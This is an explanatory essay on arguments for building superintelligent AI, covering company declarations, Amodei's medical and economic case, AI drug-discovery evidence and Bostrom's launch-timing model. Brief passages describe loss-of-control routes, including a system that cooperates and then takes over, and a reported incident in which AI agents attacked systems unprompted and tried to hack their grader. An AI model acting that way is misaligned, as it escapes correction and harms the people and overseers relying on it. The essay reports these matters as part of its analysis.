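# Why Build Superintelligent AI: The Reasons Given and the Objections to Them

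## What superintelligence is and who is trying to build it

Artificial superintelligence is AI that would greatly exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet. Several companies, including some of the world's largest, openly say that building it is their goal, and their leaders expect it to cure diseases, speed up science and make people much richer. Critics, including prominent AI researchers and some of these companies' own staff, warn that humans may be unable to control such a system, which could lead to human extinction. Some critics want governments to ban its development. The companies' leaders mostly accept that the danger is real, so much of the dispute is about what could justify taking the risk.

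### The basic terms

*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a late-1990s essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts wisdom and skill with people among those fields, as well as creative work in science. This early definition is still in use. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not meet it, and neither would a system that outdid every mathematician but could not negotiate. Bostrom left open how anyone would build a superintelligence.

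Other definitions of superintelligence differ in scope. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) counts only "economically relevant" domains and notes that the field has no agreed definition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) mentions a much stronger definition, on which superintelligence surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters when a company announces a date, because an AI that outperforms all of biology, with its thousands of laboratories, might come a good deal later than one that outperforms any single biologist.

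Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most intellectual tasks, and people in the field usually treat it as the step before superintelligence. An AGI could do the work of a bookkeeper, a programmer or a paralegal about as well as a competent person, while a superintelligence would do all of these jobs better than anyone alive. Companies do not always separate the terms this clearly. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence*. BGR also describes a definition that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, under which AGI meant AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes AGI as "generally smarter than humans", which is closer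 to superintelligence.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), gives social media feeds as an example of misalignment. Their algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling, but they do this by exploiting short-term preferences in a way that undermines what the same people want over the long term.

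Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. An AI that had copied itself onto computers its developers could not reach would fit this definition, but a misaligned feed does not, since the company running it can switch it off. Amadori and colleagues describe a range of routes to loss of control. At one extreme, a single system cooperates for a while and then suddenly takes over. At the other, people gradually hand economic, political and social functions to AI systems until humans have little left to decide. In November 2026, OpenAI argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

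Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Altman wrote in 2025 that researchers who use AI tools to speed up AI research already have a "larval version" of it. The startup Recursive Superintelligence has automated more of this work with a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments, checks the results and uses what it has learned to pick the next experiment. When the company became a customer of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon (2026) announced that the system had beaten a two-year human leaderboard record and set new best results on three benchmarks, including the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

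If AI could do a decade's research in a year, a possibility Altman raises, the gains could compound and AGI might quickly become superintelligence. He has not always expected that. In a December 2024 remark quoted by Time, he foresaw "a long continuation" between AGI and superintelligence.

### The declared developers

OpenAI has the longest public record on superintelligence. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published on 22 May, described it as "dramatically more capable than even AGI" and dealt mainly with how the world should oversee it. In his blog post "Reflections", which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 5 January 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI was now aiming beyond AGI, "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". That June he wrote that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), published on 11 December,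 he wrote that the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within another decade. Two months later, he said at a summit in New Delhi that early versions might be only a couple of years away, Fortune (2026) reported.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control of the future. Their post, covered in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits would rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable, so OpenAI still aims to build superintelligence, but with conditions.

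Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in May 2024 and announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, on 19 June. The company has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping its safety work ahead.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, followed on 30 July 2025 with *Personal Superintelligence*, in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "developing superintelligence is now in sight". He said the company's vision was to bring "personal superintelligence to everyone". He contrasted this with the vision of others in the industry who, he said, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work and leave humanity to live on a dole.

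Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, declared its goal of building superintelligence in a speech in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. Gao and Li reported the goal in *Alibaba eyes artificial superintelligence as ultimate goal, says CEO*. AI "will not stop at AGI" but will move on to superintelligence, Wu said, according to the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. He described three stages of development. In the first, AI learns from humans. In the second, where he placed the systems of 2025, it assists them by using tools to act in the world. In the third, it surpasses them by learning from raw data and improving itself. Alibaba was already carrying out a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on AI infrastructure.

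Microsoft started later because its earlier deal with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*. After the two companies renegotiated, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, announced on 6 November in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that his division was working towards "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people". He envisions a restricted superintelligence, mostly confined to particular domains and with limited autonomy. He also told Axios that Microsoft is pursuing recursive self-improvement, "and we should".

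The startup Recursive's whole plan is to build AI that recursively improves itself. In its announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company called this the "fastest path to superintelligence". The team intends to start with AI that improves AI and then apply the method to other sciences. Recursive launched on 13 May 2026 with $650 million in funding and a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026).

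Axios also described Anthropic, Google and various institutions in China as having similar ambitions. This is a journalist's description, which is weaker evidence of intent than a company's own statement.

Recent advances give these plans some urgency. By December 2025 OpenAI had AI that did better than most of its smartest people at the hardest intellectual competitions, and by July 2026 Recursive's system was beating human records in AI research. Anews reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work. The company has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. The same month, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).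 But Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Fortune (2026) in July that he did not think the "singularity", the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for humans to keep up with, had quite arrived.

### One builder's reasons

Company declarations tend to include little argument. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who co-founded Recursive, made a fuller case in 2026 in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He writes that he has lost sleep over the danger, and he co-authored a 2024 paper in *Science* that called on humanity to make AI safety a priority. He has also written about the particular hazards of open-ended algorithms, the kind he works on, which keep producing new things without a fixed end point and can therefore surprise the people who run them. He gives three reasons for going ahead anyway.

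His first reason is that superintelligence is, on balance, likely to be hugely beneficial despite its risks. He thinks it could relieve or even end problems such as children dying of leukaemia, parents suffering from Alzheimer's disease, people lacking clean water or schooling, and the destruction of ecosystems. He expects "massive disruption along the way" and wants society to rethink how it distributes resources so that the worst-off gain too.

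He also believes that humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so he thinks the best thing he can do is work on making it as safe, aligned and beneficial as possible. He thinks the field needs talented people who care about safety, and he says he respects those who prefer to stay out.

Clune's remaining reason is that techniques from open-ended and self-improving AI can help researchers find out what is wrong with a model. He cites two examples from his own and his colleagues' work. Rainbow Teaming generates a wide variety of adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. In Automated Capability Discovery, a model explores what models can do. Such methods reveal surprising abilities and failures without a person having to think of each test in advance, and developers can then patch the weaknesses. Clune expects to keep developing such tools as AI grows more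 powerful.

### What a full justification needs

These reasons do different jobs, and one can hold any of them without the others.

The claim that the benefits of superintelligence outweigh its risks is a value judgment. To support it, a builder has to estimate how likely the good and bad outcomes are and decide how to weigh them, for instance how many cured diseases could make up for a small chance of extinction. Even if the claim is true, it does not settle whether to build superintelligence now. Building it now might be better than never building it but worse than building it twenty years later, when researchers might know more about how to control it. A builder also has to say what would happen if they did not build it.

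Clune responds that superintelligence is inevitable. If others will build it regardless, staying out only means that they build it without one's help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if careful researchers stay away and 15 per cent if they join in. Joining then looks like the better choice even to someone who finds 15 per cent appalling and wishes nobody would build superintelligence at all. That person's decision no longer depends on whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

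But the numbers leave out any effect that joining has on timing or on the prospects for a general halt. If the careful researchers also bring superintelligence forward by several years, or if their refusal would have helped to persuade governments to stop everyone, the five percentage points are no longer enough to settle whether they should join. So the claim about abstaining has to cover the difference that one's own participation makes as well as what rivals will do. Clune's point about safety methods is partly relevant here, since it describes specifically what research like his could add. It also bears on the value of building superintelligence, because anything that lowers the risk improves the balance between risk and benefit.

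Neither claim is about who has the right to decide. A surgeon who is right that an operation will probably help, and that no better surgeon is available, must still ask the patient. Superintelligence puts everyone in the patient's position. Clune ends with what "I personally believe I should" do, which is fair because people had asked him about his own choice of work. But a company that intends to change the circumstances of the whole world also needs to claim that it has the right to impose the risk, or that somebody with that right has given it permission.

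OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". According to *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, a report by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, they also claimed that superintelligence would lead to a much better world and that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. They said people around the world should democratically set the bounds of AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Suleyman raised the same difficulty in 2025 when he asked how certain anyone could be of keeping control, and who would make that assessment. Altman wrote in a post on 30 November 2026 that society would soon "have to decide how much smarter than people" it is willing to let AI become.

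## The case from benefits: medicine, science and prosperity

The people building superintelligence most often justify it in public by the good it might do, and many of their examples are medical. The most detailed version of this argument is Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and used to work in biology and neuroscience. His essay describes what AI could achieve if everything goes right, not how likely that is.

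### Millions of expert scientists

Amodei writes about "powerful AI" rather than superintelligence. He means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, work on a task for weeks without supervision, and direct laboratory equipment or human assistants. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can pursue separate projects or collaborate. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even if a single copy might fall short of superintelligence, no existing research institution could compete with the whole group.

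Amodei argues that extra intelligence would speed up science only until something else runs short. He borrows this idea from economics, in which an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He rejects the prediction that advanced AI will transform the world within days, because hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run. He finds it just as implausible that limits on real-world data and social obstacles would keep AI from adding much, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster.

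Several things can limit progress, even with superintelligent AI. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that an enormously better computer could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, clinical trial rules and people's reluctance to change their habits also constrain progress, and the laws of physics set limits that nobody can overcome.

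Amodei expects AI to work around many of these limits eventually, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers can now learn only from live animals. One writer in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks he still gives the limits too much weight. The writer argues that AI would put in many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic, so it is hard to be confident that any given bottleneck is unavoidable. That is a good reason to be unsure about the limits, but it does not identify any particular way round them.

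Amodei thinks that AI will probably build smarter AI but that this will matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit progress. If he is right, his argument supports reaching the level of a country of geniuses much more strongly than it supports going far beyond it.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's central estimate is about biology. He asks readers to picture AI as a virtual biologist who designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants and invents new methods, a much bigger role than analysing existing data. He estimates that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Many are tools for measuring living things or intervening in them precisely, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks such discoveries could be made at least ten times as fast if there were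 many more talented researchers.

Amodei's evidence comes from the history of the field. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Small, neglected projects have often succeeded, so money does not seem to be the main constraint. Many discoveries do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel. At ten times the usual rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10 years. Amodei is very sceptical that AI could do a century's work in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

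The CRISPR example is less persuasive than it looks, because researchers remember the overlooked connection that worked but don't count the equally promising ones that would have failed. Telling the two apart takes experiments, and Amodei says AI can speed up experiments only so much. He also calls the tenfold figure a guess.

New treatments must also pass clinical trials, which often take years. Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work. When a cancer drug adds only a few months of life, researchers need a huge study to measure the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. Drugs that work very well can get through trials faster. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks delays of about a year per drug are compatible with his forecast. But COVID-19 infections were so common that a trial could soon show whether a vaccine prevented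 them. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would have to wait years to see who developed it, unless they found an early sign that reliably predicts it.

If the estimate holds, Amodei expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, prevent Alzheimer's, cure most genetic and mental illness, and perhaps extend the human lifespan to 150 years. He also thinks cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95 per cent or more, and notes in support that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate, however, the death rate would fall by 64 per cent in fifty years and 87 per cent in a hundred, and a 95 per cent cut would take almost 150 years. Cancer research would therefore have to speed up even more than he predicts for biology as a whole.

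Amodei himself says that human biologists would eventually make most of this progress without AI. AI would mainly speed it up, which would benefit people who would otherwise die or suffer while waiting. This is why some supporters treat longer lives as a reason to hurry.

Two years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) repeated that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". In 2024 he had counted from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought might come as early as 2026. He now counts from September 2026, which puts the cures between 2031 and 2036. He also gave personal reasons for urgency. His father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Yet in the same essay he calls for slowing AI development, because he believes that even an extra year or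 two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. So the best-known advocate of the medical case does not think it requires developing AI as fast as possible, although some patients would die during the delay.

### Prosperity and personal power

Amodei is less confident about poverty than about disease. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. When he wrote, average income was about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is for developing economies to grow by 20 per cent a year, with half of the growth coming from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. Ten years at that rate would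 turn $2,000 into about $12,400, which is close to China's level in 2024, but five years would produce only about $5,000. Population growth would lower both figures. The fastest precedent he cites is East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century.

He does not expect AI to inherently favour peace or democracy. He warns that it could help autocrats with propaganda and surveillance as readily as it helps their opponents, so people will have to fight for a good outcome. He also thinks AI will eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economic system no longer makes sense. A universal basic income might be part of the answer, but he admits nobody has worked out the rest.

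Altman makes a broader promise in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he describes intelligence and energy as the fundamental limits on human progress and expects both to become abundant in the 2030s. AI would speed up research, and robots would build more robots, chip factories and data centres, until intelligence cost little more than the electricity needed to run it. With abundant intelligence and energy "(and good governance)", he writes, "we can theoretically have anything else". The condition of good governance covers most of what could go wrong after the technical work succeeds. For instance, Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thinks the world will get rich so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before. Governments might still not adopt them. He proposes solving alignment, then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated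 in any person, company or country.

*Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a newsletter article friendly to technological growth, describes Altman as "hardly a disinterested observer". Amodei likewise says that companies in his own industry can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits. Their stake in the industry is a reason to check their forecasts against results, but it does not make the forecasts wrong.

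In Meta's letter, Zuckerberg agrees that superintelligence will speed up progress, but he thinks its most meaningful effect will be on what individuals can do. Everyone would have an AI that knows them deeply and helps them reach their goals, create things, have adventures and be better friends. People would carry it with them in devices such as glasses that see and hear what they do. He points out that 90 per cent of people were farmers 200 years ago and that technology has steadily freed people to choose other pursuits.

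This promise is harder to test than a cure. It is also unclear why fulfilling it would require superintelligence, since a much weaker assistant could help someone learn the piano or remember a friend's birthday. Zuckerberg's objection to central control is stronger, but it concerns how to distribute superintelligence, and someone could accept it while doubting that anyone should build superintelligence.

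### What AI had delivered by late 2026

Science has already gained a good deal from AI. Amodei's main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and won its creators the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2026 AI systems also proved theorems that had been open for decades, an ability he includes in his definition of powerful AI. Unlike a proof, which is finished once someone has checked it, a drug design is only a hypothesis about what a molecule will do in the human body, and most of these hypotheses turn out to be wrong.

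AI can now produce these designs quickly. In Abu Dhabi, the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine took less than 12 months to design a cancer drug and select it as a candidate for development, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE develops first AI-discovered drug candidate in less than 12 months* (2026). The team generated and tested more than 90 molecules. When the company announced the drug in April 2026, it had suppressed tumours in animals, but human trials had not begun.

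Most drugs fail in human trials. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* lists the usual success rates, using figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people, and about 70 per cent of drugs move on. In Phase 2, researchers look for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and about 33 per cent move on. Phase 3 compares the drug with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients, and 25 to 30 per cent succeed. Together, these rates imply that about six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter trials reach the regulator.

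As of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). But in September China's regulator conditionally approved Mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19 that Global Times describes in *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*. The developers first used a laboratory method to screen 49 billion compounds, which left more than 100 promising ones. An AI model cut these to nine within days, and six of the nine were highly active. It took three and a half years to discover the candidate and complete the trials. AI saved the team a lot of laboratory work, but people and older methods did much of the rest.

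The drug closest to FDA approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. In two Phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. More than 90 per cent of those who responded kept the benefit to week 60, the medical outlet AJMC (2026) reported. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the drug by combining machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Amodei's view is that highly effective drugs can move quickly. Zasocitinib is highly effective, yet about seven years will have passed between the identification of the compound in 2020 and the FDA's decision, due in early 2027. Like most diseases, psoriasis is not an emergency on the scale of COVID-19.

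Rentosertib, another Insilico drug, is a better test of what AI itself can contribute. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. AI chose both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK that nobody had linked to fibrosis before. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company went from the target to a candidate ready for preclinical testing in 18 months, where traditional methods would have taken three to four years. In a trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. These results are encouraging, but the trial was small and short.

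A Phase 3 trial of rentosertib began in September 2026. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial will follow 320 patients at 47 centres in China for a year. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial if all goes well. AI saved about two years at the beginning of the drug's development, which is less time than this last stage is expected to take.

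Other AI-discovered drugs have done worse. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the treatment did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, 2026). In May 2025 the biotechnology company Recursion shelved three prospective drugs to cut costs (Fortune, *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*, 2025). One analysis cited by IntuitionLabs found only 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in clinical development, or about 1 per cent.

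AI-discovered drugs have had mixed success in clinical trials overall. A 2024 analysis by Boston Consulting Group, cited by IntuitionLabs, found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1 but only about 40 per cent passed Phase 2, which is close to the historical average. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports newer but limited data, in which 45 per cent of drugs from AI-focused companies advanced from Phase 2, against 29 per cent across the industry. If 85 per cent of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1, 45 per cent passed Phase 2 and the usual share passed Phase 3, about ten or eleven in every 100 would reach the regulator instead of six or seven. That would be a large commercial advantage, but far from enough to cure most diseases.

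The Phase 2 figures matter most, because this is where researchers often learn that a drug hits its target but does not help the patient. ProMarket argues that finding molecules was never the main constraint and that working out which targets drive disease would bring a larger benefit. Drug companies seem to share this caution. Singh found that several partnerships announced in 2025 at more than $5 billion paid only 2 per cent of that sum up front, with the rest depending on later success.

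None of this refutes Amodei's forecast, which is about AI that does nearly everything a biologist does. The drugs now in late trials came from the specialised tools of several years ago. But the same delay means there is almost no clinical evidence for his forecast yet. The AI systems of 2026 may be finding much better drug targets, but it will take years of trials to find out.

### Whether more intelligence would solve poverty and climate change

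*Machines of Loving Grace* and *The Gentle Singularity* both rest on the idea that more intelligence would help with most of humanity's problems. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for the forthcoming book *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, attacks this idea. It denies that intelligence is a single scale on which superintelligence sits higher than humans. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different mental abilities, each suited to the animal's way of life. Extra ability may be useless in the wrong setting, or even harmful if it uses extra energy or brings in more information than the animal can sort through.

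An AI superior in every respect would avoid this problem, but the author thinks nobody knows how to build one. Its vast calculations might also take so long that its answer to climate change would come too late. A more limited AI would be more practical, but its designers would have to choose its abilities and might leave out some that the problem requires.

Even the right abilities might not be enough to solve poverty and climate change, which persist partly because many people, companies and governments act in their own short-term interest. Somebody has to persuade them to act differently. A solution also has to work, arrive in time, use limited resources and be morally acceptable to everyone. The author points out that no such solution may exist, and finds that enthusiasts explain very little about how superhuman abilities would produce one.

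The draft's latest sources date from 2024, and advances in AI have since made some of its doubts out of date. The author saw no good reason to assume that fluency in language could turn into scientific creativity, and was unsure whether existing methods could lead even to AGI. Since then, systems descended from language models have proved open theorems and beaten human records in AI research. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors. The draft also says there is no reason to be confident that superintelligence is even possible, a claim that is now hard to defend.

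A weaker form of the objection to a single scale of intelligence still holds. It hardly affects Amodei's argument, because he names the fields in which his AI must excel and acknowledges that intelligence may be a collection of separate abilities. But it is a reason not to assume that an AI that is brilliant at mathematics will be equally good at reforming a corrupt ministry.

The author has become more worried about control, arguing that an AI that can solve problems beyond human ability needs the freedom to set its own goals and may then choose bad ones. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the grader evaluating their performance. Nobody was hurt, but he thinks a more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe.

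The political objection is the hardest to answer, and Amodei accepts part of it. He says any plan for economic development must account for corruption and weak institutions, and he does not think governments should hand their economic policy to an AI. His best reply is that technology can shrink a political problem. A malaria vaccine given only once is much easier to distribute than a drug people need every time they fall ill. If clean energy and carbon removal become cheap enough, governments will need less persuading to cut emissions. Mobile phones spread across sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary markets, without any grand agreement.

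This reply works best for technologies that individuals can adopt on their own. Amodei himself cites nuclear power as a technology that works but that collective political decisions have held back. A superintelligent engineer could design a safer reactor and still fail to persuade any town to host it. A more persuasive AI might do better, but the town's residents would then have reason to ask whether the decision was really theirs.

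The author mainly criticises a gamble in which supporters accept more warming now in the hope that superintelligence will repair the damage later. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has argued for going all in on AI data centres on the grounds that the world will miss its climate goals anyway. The gamble succeeds only if AI finds a remedy in time and governments adopt it. The progress since 2024 makes the remedy more likely, but gives little reason to expect governments to act on it.

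## The case from mortality: Bostrom's argument for moving soon

Amodei accepts that some patients would die during a delay, but still wants AI development to slow down. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tried to calculate how long a delay would be worth those deaths. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the working paper as a shock to people who knew Bostrom for his warnings that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Bostrom has not withdrawn those warnings, but he argues that even a large risk of extinction can be worth taking for people who will otherwise die of something else within a few decades.

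### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom rejects the comparison critics sometimes make between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play roulette is unharmed, but everyone alive today will die anyway unless medicine changes drastically. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and the risk accumulates. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but if it works it brings many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends partly on how dangerous the operation is and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available.

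Bostrom's approach depends on a person-affecting moral view, which counts only benefits and harms to people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the value of future people whose existence depends on our choices. When a patient dies in surgery, the family carries on, but an AI catastrophe could also prevent every later generation from existing. The person-affecting view does not count the loss of those generations. Bostrom also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation and whether digital minds have moral status.

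### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only options are to launch superintelligence today or never. He assumes the average person has 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He also assumes that if the launch fails, everyone dies immediately, and if it succeeds, medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, and someone whose risk stayed at that level would live another 1,400 years on average.

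If P is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching gives an average of (1 − P) × 1,400 years of life, which is more than 40 as long as P is below 97 per cent.

The general version uses yearly death rates. Someone who faces the same chance m of dying every year has a life expectancy of 1/m, so a rate of 1 in 40 means 40 years. Let m0 be the rate before launch and m1 the rate after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. Never launching gives q0/m0 quality-adjusted years. Launching gives (1 − P) × q1/m1. So launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

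P < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would drop from 97 to 33 per cent. If it also made life twice as good, the threshold would be 67 per cent.

Bostrom has told critics that it would be highly misleading to say this model makes a 97 per cent risk "acceptable". The model shows only that average lifespan would rise, which can happen even when early death is very likely. For example, a 96 per cent chance of dying tomorrow combined with a 4 per cent chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 56 years.

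### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. To compare the two effects, Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the catastrophe probability at a constant rate k. If the risk today is p0, then after t years it is P(t) = p0 × e^(−kt). Someone alive now can expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − P(t))/m1

more years if the launch happens at time t. The part before the plus sign is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The part after it is their chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and the length of life that follows.

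The best time to launch is when a little more waiting stops helping. Per year of delay, a person gains a year of ordinary life plus a reduction in risk worth kP/m1 years. They also face a chance m0 of dying before the launch, which would cost them (1 − P)/m1 years. Setting 1 + kP/m1 equal to m0(1 − P)/m1 and rearranging gives

P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k).

It is better to wait while the risk is above this level and to launch once it falls to it. Bostrom's appendix gives the same result, solved for the launch date: t = (1/k) × ln[p0(m0 + k)/(m0 − m1)].

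Suppose safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, which makes k about 0.105. With m0 at 0.025 and m1 at 0.0007, the threshold is 18.6 per cent. If the risk is 50 per cent today, it reaches the threshold in 9.4 years. Launching today would give existing people 700 years on average. Waiting 9.4 years is the best plan for them, at about 910 years, even though the launch would still have a nearly one in five chance of killing them all. Waiting thirty years would give them only about 670, although the risk would have fallen to 2 per cent, because in the model more than half of them would have died by then.

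The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that faster safety progress can either lengthen or shorten the best wait. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best choice is to launch at once if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, because waiting reduces it so little. The best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, 3.9 years if it falls by 50 per cent and 1.7 years if it falls by 90 per cent. If the risk never falls, the threshold is again 97 per cent, as in the choice between now and never. For a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years but the formula gives about 31, so that entry looks like a mistake.

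### How far the answer depends on the inputs

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. To test how much one of them matters, the table below changes only how long people live after a successful launch, keeping the 50 per cent starting risk and the 10 per cent yearly reduction. The middle row uses Amodei's hope of a 150-year lifespan, which would give someone now aged 33 another 117 years.

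| Years left after success | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Risk at the best launch date | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 18.6% | 9.4 years |
| 117 | 66% | 12.6% | 13 years |
| 60 | 33% | 6.4% | 19.5 years |

The case for moving soon therefore depends on superintelligence more or less ending ageing. If it only improved medicine enough to add two decades to people's lives, existing people would do best to wait about twice as long.

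The death rate before launch matters just as much, and Bostrom's figure is too high for the next few years. A constant rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year, gives the right life expectancy but overstates how many people die early. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.76 per cent of the world's population. Most people with 40 years left will die near the end of that period, so a short delay causes fewer deaths than the model implies. With a rate of 0.76 per cent, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent and the best wait grows to about twenty years. That wait is somewhat too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older, but realistic death rates would still make the best wait a good deal longer than nine years.

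### Impatience, quality of life and caution

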